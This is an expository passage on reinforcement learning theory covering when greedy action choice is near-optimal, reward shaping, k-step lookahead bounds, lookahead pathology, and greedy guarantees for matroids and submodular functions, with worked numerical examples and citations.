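A score can be wrong without changing the agent's choice. In the earlier example, the courier estimated the long-run values of roads A and B as 6 and 9, when the true values were 5 and 11, so the larger error was 2. If neither error exceeds 2, road A scores at most 7 and road B at least 9, so the courier always chooses road B.

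If Q* for the best action exceeds Q* for the second best by more than 2e, greedy choice is optimal in that state. The best action's score is at most e too low and any other action's score is at most e too high, so the errors can't reverse their order. If several actions tie for best, "second best" means the best of the remaining actions.

The 2eH bound allows for a mistake at every step, but mistakes are possible only where the lead is 2e or less. If e is 1 and an agent meets four such steps in an episode of 50 decisions, it can lose at most 8, rather than the 100 that the bound allows. If it meets none, it loses nothing. Bertsekas proves a related result in *Contractive Models*. In a problem with a finite number of policies, enough exact value backups always give an optimal greedy policy, even if the values are still slightly wrong.

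Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far from accurate. His example is a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, in which repeated value backups improve the estimate. Over k rounds, the largest error shrank roughly in proportion to 0.95^k and the loss roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to less than 1%.

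He also proved a general version for problems with two actions. It assumes that the share of states where the lead is above zero but no more than t is at most proportional to t^ζ, where a larger ζ (zeta) means close calls are rarer. The bound on the average loss is then proportional to e^(1+ζ). If ζ is 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter, because it halves both the maximum share of states where the agent might choose wrongly and the maximum loss from each wrong choice. If ζ is 0, which means assuming nothing about close calls, the bound shrinks only as fast as the error, as in Singh and Yee's result.

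Farahmand's theorem guarantees nothing, however, if some policy can reach states that the optimal policy never visits in the long run. The theorem weights states by how often the optimal policy visits them in the long run, and multiplies the bound by a factor that reflects how much more often other policies might visit them. For states the optimal policy never visits, that factor is infinite. This is common in deterministic environments, where an optimal policy may settle into a small loop of states. The rule about a lead of more than 2e still holds in each state.

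### Building the future into the reward

A designer can change the rewards so that good long-run choices are rewarded immediately, instead of giving the agent an estimate of later rewards. This is risky if done carelessly. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for progress towards a goal while it learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again and again.

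Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to do this in 1999, called *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) ("phi"), the potential, to each state. For a move from s to s′, the new reward is

r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gets a bonus when it moves to a state with a higher potential and a penalty when it moves to one with a lower potential. Without discounting, riding in a loop brings no net bonus because the agent ends at the potential where it started. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem that adding any bounded potential in this way leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The added terms cancel over an episode, as the V* terms did in the sum of step losses, and leave only −Φ at the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.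 For this to hold in a finite episode, the potential must also be zero at the end.

The theorem concerns agents that maximise the whole sum of shaped rewards. An agent that looks only at the next reward needs a good potential, and V* is a perfect one. For the courier, V* is 11 at the fork, 10 and then 6 along road B, and 0 everywhere else:

| Road | First shaped reward | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
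| A | 5 + 0 − 11 = −6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 + 10 − 11 = 0 | 4 + 6 − 10 = 0 | 6 + 0 − 6 = 0 |

A courier who is greedy on the shaped immediate reward now compares −6 with 0 and takes road B. This works in any problem because, with V* as the potential, the shaped reward is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the same score that fixes beam search. Since optimal actions score 0, the optimal value of every state in the shaped problem is zero, as Mahajan points out in his lecture notes *Reward Shaping*. A greedy agent in effect estimates later value as zero, which is correct in the shaped problem.

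With any other potential, the agent acts greedily with Φ as its value estimate, because the term −Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state and doesn't affect their ranking. Singh and Yee's bound therefore applies, with e as the largest difference between Φ and V*. If the potential is 3 after turning onto road A and 0 after turning onto road B, the greedy courier compares 8 with 1 and takes road A. A courier who adds up all the shaped rewards still prefers road B.

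Adamczyk and colleagues note that using V* as the potential is circular, because the designer would have to solve the problem first. Some tasks have simple substitutes, such as the distance to the goal on a grid. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's Q estimates at the potential, so a good substitute helps in the same way as good initial estimates.

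Adamczyk and colleagues propose using the agent's current estimate of V*, multiplied by a number η (eta), and updating it as the agent learns. In tests on 40 Atari games, this sped up learning overall, and an η of about 2 worked best. Their convergence proof covers only values of η below (1 − γ) / (1 + γ), which is about 0.005 when γ is 0.99. The smallest positive η in the Atari tests was 0.5, so the evidence for the useful settings is experimental.

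### Small losses and missed goals

Singh and Yee qualify their own theorem by noting that a small loss in discounted return may not mean "near success" at the task. Suppose the only reward is 100 for reaching a goal, and the shortest route gets there on the 100th step. With γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 100 × 0.9^99 at the start, or about 0.003, so an agent that never reaches it loses only about 0.003 in discounted return. With γ = 0.99, the same agent loses about 37.

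Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the bound 2γe / (1 − γ) from 198e to 18e, but the estimate must then be more than a thousand times as accurate to guarantee that the agent reaches the goal. The guarantee requires the bound to be smaller than the value of the goal at the start, so e must be below about 0.19 at γ = 0.99 and below about 0.00016 at γ = 0.9. Singh and Yee therefore advise choosing rewards and discount factors so that small numerical errors can't produce a policy that fails at what matters.

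## Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

An agent that knows the rewards and transitions doesn't have to rely on one score per action. It can add up the rewards along several short plans and compare the totals. In *k-step lookahead*, the agent considers every plan of k actions and takes the first action of the plan with the highest sum of k rewards. With k = 1, this is greedy choice on immediate reward. The courier's fork, where road A pays 5, 0, 0 and road B pays 1, 4, 6, shows the effect of a larger k:

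| k | Total for road A | Total for road B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | B |

After the first action, the agent discards the rest of the plan and makes a new k-step plan from the state it has reached. Engineers call this *receding-horizon control* or model predictive control. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers also began using it to control chemical processes. Replanning lets the agent react to surprises, but in a deterministic world that the agent knows completely, the only new information is the one reward that has just entered the planning window.

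### Escaping the first trap

In the environment of Proposition 3.1, action a leads to no reward and action b leads to a reward of M one step later. In Proposition 3.3, Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that a lookahead agent chooses b, because it simulates both actions and finds totals of 0 and M. They give the required depth as k = 1 and conclude that one step of lookahead has strictly better worst-case guarantees than step-wise choice.

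The lookahead depth depends on how one counts steps. The proof adds two rewards for each action, one for the action itself and one for the forced step after it. Appendix B of the same paper defines k-step lookahead as a sum of k rewards, as above. Under that definition, an agent with k = 1 computes a total of 0 for both actions. The appendix breaks ties by the local score, which favours a, so the agent earns nothing. It needs k = 2 to do better. Bertsekas uses "one-step lookahead" for an agent that adds the immediate reward to an estimate of the next state's value. This is the agent in Singh and Yee's theorem.

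The proposition is also too broad as worded. It covers "any policy" that relies only on step-wise scores, which would include greedy choice on Q*. The proof works only for scores that rank a above b.

The two agents differ in more than depth, because one uses the rewards and the other doesn't. The repaired environment is a better test because both agents can use the rewards there. In it, a gives a reward of 1 and then −1, while b gives 0 and then 100. With k = 1, the agent takes a, as before. With k = 2, it compares a total of 0 for a with 100 for b, and the extra step alone leads it to take b.

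But it is easy to construct a problem on which the deeper agent fails too. If a gives rewards of 1, 0, −1 and b gives 0, 0, 100, an agent with k = 2 compares totals of 1 and 0, takes a, and ends with a total reward of 0. The same construction works for any fixed k, provided the episode is longer than k steps.

### Rewards just beyond the window

Proposition B.1 in the same paper measures the damage when no single reward can exceed a maximum R. For any k below the horizon H, Wang, Wu and colleagues construct a deterministic environment in which k-step lookahead has a gap of at least

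R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The environment is a chain of forks, each with a good road and a decoy. Neither road gives any reward for the first k steps. On the next step, the good road gives a reward of R and the decoy gives none, and both roads reach the same next fork. At each fork, the agent looks k steps ahead, finds a total reward of 0 for both roads, and takes the decoy because the tie-breaking score favors it. One step later, the missed reward would be within the k-step window, but by then the agent can't change roads.

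With 20 decisions and k = 4, each stretch takes five steps and the formula gives a gap of 3R. (A fourth stretch would fit exactly into the 20 steps, so the construction can in fact produce a gap of 4R.)

Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the worst-case gap grows in proportion to H / (k + 1). Their proof shows that the worst-case gap is at least this large, but it can be much larger. The chain of forks is a mild case, because a wrong turn loses the agent one reward and doesn't affect later forks.

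Suppose instead that there is one fork and the roads never meet again. Neither road gives any reward for the first k steps. After that, the good road gives R at every step and the other still gives nothing. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses (H − k) × R, which is 16R with 20 decisions and k = 4. Using the step losses from the previous section, the chain has three losses of R, while the single fork has one loss of 16R.

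| k (with H = 20, R = 1) | Gap from Proposition B.1 | Gap from one irreversible choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 3 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 |
| 19 | 0 | 1 |

Increasing the lookahead from one step to four removes two thirds of the loss in the first column but less than a sixth in the second. In the second column, the loss disappears only when the window covers the whole episode.

Neither example depends on a tie. If the wrong road gives a tiny reward on its first step, the agent strictly prefers it, and the gap shrinks by only that amount.

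When all rewards lie between 0 and R, no environment can cause a larger loss than the single fork. Let W be the highest total the agent finds in its first window. Each time the agent moves, it collects one reward, and the best total in the new window is at least as large as what was left of the old plan. By the end of the episode, it has therefore collected at least W. The optimal policy collects at most W in its first k steps, so it can be ahead by at most (H − k)R, the most it can collect in the remaining steps. For k = 1, this is the earlier limit of 49 for greedy choice over 50 steps. The limit no longer holds if rewards can be negative. For example, a wrong road that gives a reward of −R at every step after the window would double the gap from 16R to 32R.

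The loss from a short window therefore depends on whether the agent can recover from a wrong turn. If a courier can always get from the wrong road to the right one in three legs, and each road gives the same reward whenever the courier drives it, a wrong turn loses at most 4R, with up to R lost on the turn itself and up to 3R while getting back. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* studies such features for agents with an accurate model. Some of the features that limit the loss depend only on the rewards, some only on the transitions, and some on how the two interact.

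### Ending the search with an estimate

An agent that adds up only the next k rewards in effect treats all later rewards as zero. It can do better by adding an estimate V̂ of the value of the state where each plan ends. With a discount factor γ, it scores each plan by the discounted sum of its k rewards plus γ^k × V̂(final state).

If V̂ is never more than e away from V*, the policy's discounted return falls short of the best possible by at most

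2γ^k e / (1 − γ).

For k = 1, this is Singh and Yee's bound, and the general case follows from it. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) describes k-step lookahead as greedy choice on an estimate that has gone through k − 1 value backups. Each backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ, because the agent knows the rewards exactly and the estimate is discounted by one more step. After k − 1 backups, the error is at most γ^(k−1) × e. Substituting this for e in 2γe / (1 − γ) gives the general bound.

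With e = 1, the bound takes these values:

| k | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 198 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 181 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 121 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 73 |

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is 100, and the bound falls below that only when k is at least 69. Looking further ahead reduces the bound quickly only when the agent discounts heavily.

Without discounting, the backups don't shrink the error. In an episode of H decisions, the total for each action is within e of Q* until the window reaches the end of the episode, and exact from then on. The agent can lose at most 2e at each of the first H − k decisions, so the gap is at most 2e(H − k). Each extra step of lookahead lowers this bound by only 2e, so a much better guarantee requires a much better estimate.

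Bertsekas points out that with discounting and a finite number of states and actions, a long enough window gives an exactly optimal policy however bad the estimate is, because looking further ahead has the same effect as applying more value backups to the estimate. With a window of k steps, an error of up to e in the estimate changes each action's total by at most γ^k × e. If e = 1, γ = 0.99 and the best action always leads by at least 0.1, a window of 299 steps is enough.

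Bertsekas also offers an explanation of why lookahead often does far better than such bounds suggest. He interprets lookahead as a step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solving the resulting straight-line equation. The curve here comes from Bellman's equation, which sets the value of each state to the best available sum of reward and next value. Fixing a policy removes the choice of action, so the equation becomes a straight line, and its solution is the policy's true value. The line for the policy that is greedy on V̂ touches the curve at V̂, so that policy's true value is the result of one Newton step from V̂. Newton steps are very accurate once the guess is reasonably close.

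His main illustration is a control problem with costs instead of rewards, in which a controller has to bring a number x to zero. With all the problem's constants set to 1, the controller chooses a push u at each step, which incurs a cost of x² + u² and changes x to x + u. The lowest possible total cost is about 1.618x². Suppose the controller estimates it at 3x², which is 85% too high. One-step lookahead in Bertsekas's sense then gives a policy with a total cost of 1.667x², 3% above the optimum. Two-step lookahead first improves the estimate to 1.75x² with a value backup, and the resulting policy has a total cost of 1.619x², less than 0.1% above the optimum.

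This accuracy depends on starting with an estimate close enough to the solution. In the two-state example from the previous section, an error of 1 caused a loss of 198. Bertsekas states this condition and adds that longer lookahead widens the range of estimates from which the Newton step works well.

### The cost of searching deeper

The number of plans to compare is the number of actions per state raised to the power k. The bound above becomes informative at 69 steps, where even two actions per state give about 6 × 10^20 plans.

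Value backups greatly reduce the computation needed for lookahead when many plans lead to the same state, as they do for a courier in a small town. They help less in chess or in editing a large program, where two plans seldom lead to the same state.

Random transitions make the tree wider still, because each action can lead to many states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an agent doesn't have to examine them all. Their algorithm needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. For each action, the algorithm

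1. draws C possible next states from the simulator,
2. estimates the value of each by repeating the whole procedure from there, with one step less to go, and
3. averages the C estimates, discounts the average and adds the immediate reward.

The algorithm picks the action with the highest result. With A actions and a search d steps deep, it makes on the order of (A × C)^d simulator calls. Kearns and colleagues proved that suitable values of C and d bring the policy within any chosen distance ε of optimal from every state, and that neither value depends on the number of states. The algorithm can therefore plan in a world with infinitely many states, where working backwards through every state is impossible.

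The guarantee is still far from practical. With two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 1, the theorem's formulas require more than 10^800 calls. Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to speed up the algorithm, and one of them, sampling fewer states at deeper levels, reduces the running time to about its square root. In a deterministic environment, one sample per action is enough, and the algorithm becomes ordinary exhaustive search over A^d plans.

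They also proved that some exponential growth in computation with depth is unavoidable. Their example is a tree in which every state has two actions and a single randomly chosen endpoint holds the only reward. An agent with only a simulator has to try endpoints until it finds the right one, and a tree of depth 20 has about a million of them. A local score that pointed even roughly towards the reward would remove most of this work, so a good score helps a planning agent as well as a greedy one.

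Game programs combine the two. The chess and Go program AlphaZero uses a trained neural network to evaluate positions and choose which lines of play to follow, so it can look far ahead along a few of them. According to Bertsekas, it plays much better this way than when the network picks moves directly. Backgammon programs look only a step or two ahead because the dice multiply the possibilities. The 1996 version of TD-Gammon extended its short search with *rollouts*, playing out many simulated games with a simple policy and averaging the results.

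### When looking further makes things worse

Greater depth improves the guarantee but not every decision, even when the agent's knowledge is perfect. Suppose road C pays 1, 0, 10 and road D pays 0, 2, 0. With k = 1, the courier takes road C and ends up with 11. With k = 2, the totals are 1 and 2, so the courier takes road D and earns 2. With k = 3, the courier takes road C again. The one-step courier beat the two-step courier by luck, but a short test on such roads would favour the one-step courier.

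A more systematic problem arises when the agent has to learn how its environment works. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate the transitions from limited data and then plan as if the estimates were correct. They varied how far ahead the agent planned by giving it a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate it.

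They explain the effect as a form of overfitting, meaning fitting the accidents of the data. At a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only immediate rewards, so if there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the transitions are. As the discount factor rises, more policies become optimal for some possible set of transitions. With two actions and ten states, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, provided some states offer better rewards than others. An agent with little data can then easily pick a policy that looks good only because of chance features of the sample.

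Their bound on the loss has two parts. One comes from ignoring later rewards and falls as the planning discount factor rises. The other comes from errors in the estimated transitions, and it rises with the planning discount factor and falls with more data. The bound is too loose to use for choosing a depth. With rewards of at most 1 and a true discount factor of 0.99, a planning discount factor of 0.9 makes the first part 90, while the largest possible loss is 100.

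The experiments give better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour to learn from. The true discount factor was 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps. The best discount factor for planning averaged less than 0.7, a horizon of about three steps, and rose as the agent got more data. An agent can choose its planning discount factor by *cross-validation*, planning with one part of the data and testing the plan on the rest. This came close to the best fixed discount factor at each amount of data.

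The same pattern appeared when the simulator was accurate but the agent could sample only some of the possible futures. In tests on RockSample, a standard benchmark, a tree search used 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. A deep search with few runs spreads them too thinly to produce good estimates.

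An agent can have errors in both its model and its value estimate. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, bound the loss in this case. Let m be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any set of next states. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and value estimates between 0 and V_max. If the agent finds the best k-step plan under its model, the loss is at most

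The loss from looking k steps ahead is at most 2(C + γ^k e) / (1 − γ^k), where C = m × (R × the sum of tγ^t for t = 0 to k − 1, plus kγ^k × V_max).

Sikchi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between model errors and value errors, because a longer plan relies more on the model and less on the estimate at the end. However, an intermediate depth isn't always best, because the divisor 1 − γ^k also grows with k. If V_max is R / (1 − γ), the largest return that the rewards allow, the divisor's growth exactly cancels the growth in accumulated model error. Model error then adds 2γmR / (1 − γ)² to the bound at every depth, and the bound keeps falling as k increases.

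The bound does favour an intermediate depth when the values have a much lower limit, for instance because rewards are rare. With γ = 0.99, R = 1, V_max = 10, e = 1 and m = 0.001, the two parts are:

| k | From model error | From value error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 198.0 | 200.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 18.9 | 21.7 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 10.6 |

The proof assumes that the agent carries out all k actions before it plans again, although Sikchi and colleagues' method replans at every step. This is why the bound divides by 1 − γ^k, where the earlier bound divided by 1 − γ. With a perfect model, γ = 0.99, k = 10 and e = 1, the loss is at most 18.9 for an agent that completes each plan and at most 181 for one that replans at every step. The agent that completes its plans uses the faulty estimate a tenth as often, so it has fewer chances to be misled. Replanning works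 better when the environment departs from the model's predictions, because the agent can respond at once.

In games, deeper search can lead to worse moves even when the program knows the rules perfectly. Researchers found this *lookahead pathology* in artificial games in the 1980s. It happens because of how errors in evaluating positions combine. Suppose a program wrongly evaluates a lost position as a win 10% of the time, and a player has ten possible moves that all lose. If the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one move looks like a win, and taking the highest value passes that error back up the tree. A bound like Singh and Yee's doesn't rule this out, because it limits the size of the largest error, not how often errors occur.

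*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews attempts to explain why the problem is rare in real games. A 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues found it most pronounced when players have many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions differ widely in value, and when the evaluation can take only a few values. In chess, positions a move apart usually have similar prospects, and deeper search was a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But Nau and colleagues did find the pathology in some chess endgames and in variants of the board game Kalah, and other researchers have observed it in single-agent problems.

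## Problems in which greedy choice is good enough

Suppose a cashier has coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and wants to pay out 6 with as few coins as possible. The usual method is to keep handing over the largest coin that fits. This gives 4 + 1 + 1, but 3 + 3 uses one coin fewer. Van Cott and Zhang (2023) point out in *The change-making problem for six coin values and beyond* that the same method always uses the fewest coins with American or euro coins. Whether the method is optimal therefore depends on the coin values.

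In this problem the state is the amount still owed, and an action is handing over a coin. Every coin has a reward of −1, so the cashier can't rank coins by immediate reward and uses face value as the local score. When 6 is owed, handing over the 4 leaves 2, which takes two more coins, while handing over the 3 leaves 3, which takes only one more. Q* is therefore −3 for the 4 and −2 for the 3, so ranking by face value puts them in the wrong order.

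A simple test shows whether a set of coins that already works will still work after we add a larger coin. Take the smallest multiple of the old largest coin that is at least as large as the new coin. The new set works if the greedy method pays that amount with no more coins than it would take using only the old largest coin. For example, coins of 1 and 3 work. If we add a 4, the amount to check is 6, which takes two 3s, but the greedy method uses three coins (4 + 1 + 1), so the new set fails. If we add a 5 instead, the greedy method pays 6 with two coins (5 + 1), so the set 1, 3, 5 works for every amount.

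Adding more coins can sometimes repair a set on which the greedy method fails. With coins of 1, 2, 5 and 6, the greedy method makes 10 as 6 + 2 + 2 instead of 5 + 5, and adding a 10 coin fixes this. But no collection of larger coins can repair the set 1, 3, 4.

### Matroids

Many other problems involve choosing a set of items with the greatest total weight, subject to a rule about which items can go together. The greedy method repeatedly adds the heaviest item that the rule still permits. Among rules that permit every subset of a permitted set, mathematicians know exactly which ones guarantee that this method finds a set with the greatest total weight.

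Suppose a company is choosing cables to link n towns, each cable has a value, and the company never builds a cable that closes a loop. If the available cables can connect all the towns, and the company keeps building until every remaining cable would close a loop, it always ends up with n − 1 cables, whichever ones it picked first. A rule about which selections are permitted is a *matroid* if, for every pool of items, all the permitted selections that can't be extended are the same size, so an early choice never reduces the number of later ones.

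The textbook chapter *The greedy algorithm and the independent set polytope* gives the central theorem, which it credits to Rado, Gale and Edmonds. The greedy method finds the heaviest permitted set for every assignment of non-negative weights if and only if the rule is a matroid. The proof that matroids are safe is short:

1. Suppose the items chosen so far all belong to some best set B, and the greedy method now adds item y.
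2. If y is in B, the chosen items still belong to a best set.
3. If y is not in B, the matroid property makes it possible to swap y for some item z in B that the method has not yet chosen.
4. The method could have chosen z instead of y, so y is at least as heavy. The set after the swap is therefore also a best set, and it contains y.

The same argument applies to every later choice, so the method never has to undo one.

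Job scheduling problems often lack the matroid property. Suppose a full-day job worth 5 clashes with two half-day jobs worth 4 each. The greedy method takes the full-day job and has no time for the other two, which are worth 8 together. Neither the full-day job alone nor the pair of half-day jobs can be extended, yet they contain different numbers of jobs, whereas in a matroid all selections that can't be extended have the same size.

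The loss in such problems still has a limit. In *An Analysis of the Greedy Heuristic for Independence Systems*, Korte and Hausmann (1978) take each pool of items and divide the size of the smallest selection that can't be extended by the size of the largest. They prove that the greedy total is always at least the best total multiplied by the lowest of these ratios. In the scheduling example, the lowest ratio is one half. If a rule amounts to obeying k matroids at once, the greedy total is at least 1/k of the best total.

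No such limit exists in the zero-return environment, where the reward of 100 becomes available only after the right first action. In the selection problems here, every item is available at its full weight from the start, so when the greedy method rules out an item by choosing another, the chosen item is at least as heavy. This doesn't hold for the courier, because the 6 at the end of road B isn't available at the fork.

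### Building the worst possible tour

The guarantee disappears when the goal is to complete a task as cheaply as possible. Suppose two workers must each take one of two jobs:

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Worker 2 | 2 | 100 |

The greedy method takes the smallest entry, 1, and must then take 100 for the remaining pair. Its total is 101, while the other assignment totals 4. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the ratio between the two totals as large as we like. Korte and Hausmann give a similar example to show that their guarantee doesn't carry over to minimisation.

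The greedy method can fail badly even on problems that have fast exact methods, such as assigning workers to jobs. Edmonds (1971), in *Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm*, remarks that anyone who has taught the assignment problem has probably had students propose the greedy method.

In the travelling salesman problem, the greedy method repeatedly takes the shortest remaining road that could still be part of a round trip. *Traveling Salesman Should not be Greedy* (Gutin, Yeo and Zverovich, 2001) proved that for any number of cities, some set of distances makes this method build the longest possible tour. It proved the same for always going to the nearest unvisited city.

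Gutin and Yeo (2007), in *The Greedy Algorithm for the Symmetric TSP*, give a recipe for such distances. For four cities, it can produce these:

| Road | Length | What the greedy method does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 | Takes it |
| 2–3 | 10 | Takes it |
| 1–3 | 11 | Skips it, because it would close a loop without city 4 |
| 2–4 | 11 | Skips it, because city 2 already has two roads |
| 3–4 | 15 | Takes it |
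| 1–4 | 20 | Takes it, because no other road completes the tour |

The greedy tour has length 55, and the only two other tours have lengths 52 and 47. The loss is modest here, but if road 1–4 had length 1,000, the greedy tour would have length 1,035 and the best would still have length 47.

The greedy method can also find the worst tour when there are many good ones. Gutin and Yeo prove that for any even number of cities from four up, and any chosen factor, there are distances for which a huge number of tours tie for shortest and the greedy tour is longer by that factor. For 20 cities, their formula gives more than 100 billion shortest tours.

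Bang-Jensen, Gutin and Yeo (2003) show in *When the greedy algorithm fails* that the greedy tour of n cities can be the worst possible even when all distances are whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. If there are at most (n − 1)/2 different distances, however, the greedy tour is never the unique worst tour.

Gutin and colleagues report that both greedy methods work acceptably on maps with straight-line distances. One reason is that a straight road can't be longer than a detour between the same two cities. Road 1–4 could then be no longer than 35, the length of the route through cities 2 and 3, so adding this last road could at most double the total length.

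How well the greedy method does depends on the objective as well as the map. If the salesman wants the longest tour instead of the shortest, taking the longest available road each time always produces a tour at least half as long as the longest possible. This is another of Korte and Hausmann's results.

### Diminishing returns

The value of a set isn't always the sum of its items' weights. Two sensors that watch the same room are worth less together than their separate values suggest. Suppose a building has four rooms, and the owner can afford two of these three sensors:

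| Sensor | Rooms it covers |
|---|---|
| X | 1 and 2 |
| Y | 3 and 4 |
| Z | 1 and 3 |

The greedy method adds whichever sensor covers the most new rooms. All three tie at first, so it might start with Z. X and Y would then each add only one room, and the owner would end up with three rooms covered instead of four.

The number of rooms covered is *monotone*, meaning that adding a sensor never lowers it. It is also *submodular*, meaning that a sensor adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set containing it. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* that if a function has both properties and is zero for the empty set, greedy selection of K items reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with K items. Here e is the constant 2.718, not the estimation error of earlier sections.

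Diminishing returns protect a greedy chooser because they ensure that a large remaining improvement always shows up as a large next step. Suppose the chosen items are worth 40 and the best set of K items is worth 100:

1. Adding all K items of the best set to the current ones would bring the value to at least 100, a gain of at least 60.
2. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those items separately to the current set must add up to at least 60.
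3. At least one of them must therefore add 60/K or more right now, and the greedy method picks an item that adds at least as much.

Each choice therefore closes at least 1/K of the remaining gap to the best value. After K choices, at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the gap is left, which is less than 1/e. Greedy choice is therefore guaranteed at least 75% of the best value for two items and about 65% for ten. The owner got exactly 75% with Z and X.

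Trying every item as the first choice and completing each set greedily raises the guarantee, from 70% to 83% for three items. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, proved that no algorithm with a comparable amount of computation can guarantee more. Feige showed that, for large K, no fast algorithm can improve on 1 − 1/e by any fixed amount unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

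Diminishing returns also let us check how close a particular solution is to the best one. The best value can't exceed the current value plus the K largest gains available from adding single items. Sensors Z and X cover three rooms, and the only remaining gain is one room from Y, so no pair of sensors can cover more than four.

The courier's fork doesn't have diminishing returns. If we treat the legs of road B as items, the last leg is worth nothing by itself and 6 once the first two are in place. Because the last leg's value grows as the other legs are added, a greedy chooser can see almost no gain from its next choice while a large gain is still within reach.

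### Choosing after seeing results

An agent often learns something after each choice. It might install a sensor, find that it is broken, and take this into account when placing the next one. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the 63% guarantee to such problems. At each step, the greedy policy picks the item with the highest expected gain, given everything it has observed so far. It achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best adaptive policy if no item ever has a negative expected gain and an item's expected gain never rises as the agent chooses and observes more items.

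A weaker guarantee holds when the scores contain some error. If each chosen item has at least half the highest available expected gain, the policy still reaches at least about 39% of the best value. If each choice falls short of the highest gain by at most a fixed amount, the additional loss is at most that amount times the number of choices, similar to the 2eH bound for value estimates.

Golovin and Krause apply greedy selection to marketing and medical diagnosis as well as sensors. In diagnosis, a doctor can choose the test expected to rule out illnesses with the largest total probability. They also use "treasure hunting" problems to show what goes wrong without the condition on gains. In these problems, groups of items together encode the location of a prize, but one item alone reveals nothing useful. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm for these problems can guarantee a reasonable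 fraction of the best value.

Their theory doesn't directly cover actions that change the underlying state of the world, such as deleting a file or turning onto road A, which affect what the agent can do next. It covers actions like a blood test, which reveals an illness without altering it, or installing a sensor, which doesn't affect whether the sensor works. Most sequential decision problems involve actions that change the state, so we need other evidence about when greedy choice works in them.

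### Scoring actions by random play

The main evidence comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who studied 155 deterministic environments. In 104 of them, it was optimal to act greedily by always choosing the action with the highest average return if all later actions are random. Their dataset, BRIDGE, has 67 environments from Atari games, 55 from a set of computer-generated video games called Procgen, and 33 small grid puzzles.

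They also ran PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network by trial and error, for five million steps in each environment. It found an optimal policy in 95 of them:

| Greedy choice on random-play values | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where the random-play score was good enough and in 29% of the others. In the 15 environments where PPO succeeded even though the score wasn't good enough, a few value backups corrected the score. PPO doesn't explicitly calculate random-play values, so the table shows only a correlation, but it suggests that many standard benchmarks are easy for a similar reason.

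To explain this, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a simple algorithm that doesn't know the environment's rules in advance. At each decision, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random play to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average return and moves on to the next decision. With A actions per state and H decisions, the algorithm takes H² × A^k × m steps.

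The *effective horizon* combines the two costs, searching deeper and averaging more episodes, in a single number:

h = k + log_A(m),

where log_A is the logarithm to base A, and k and m are the settings that minimise h while giving the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The total number of steps is then H² × A^h. In the worst case, a learning algorithm needs about H × A^H / 2 steps, so the full horizon is in the exponent.

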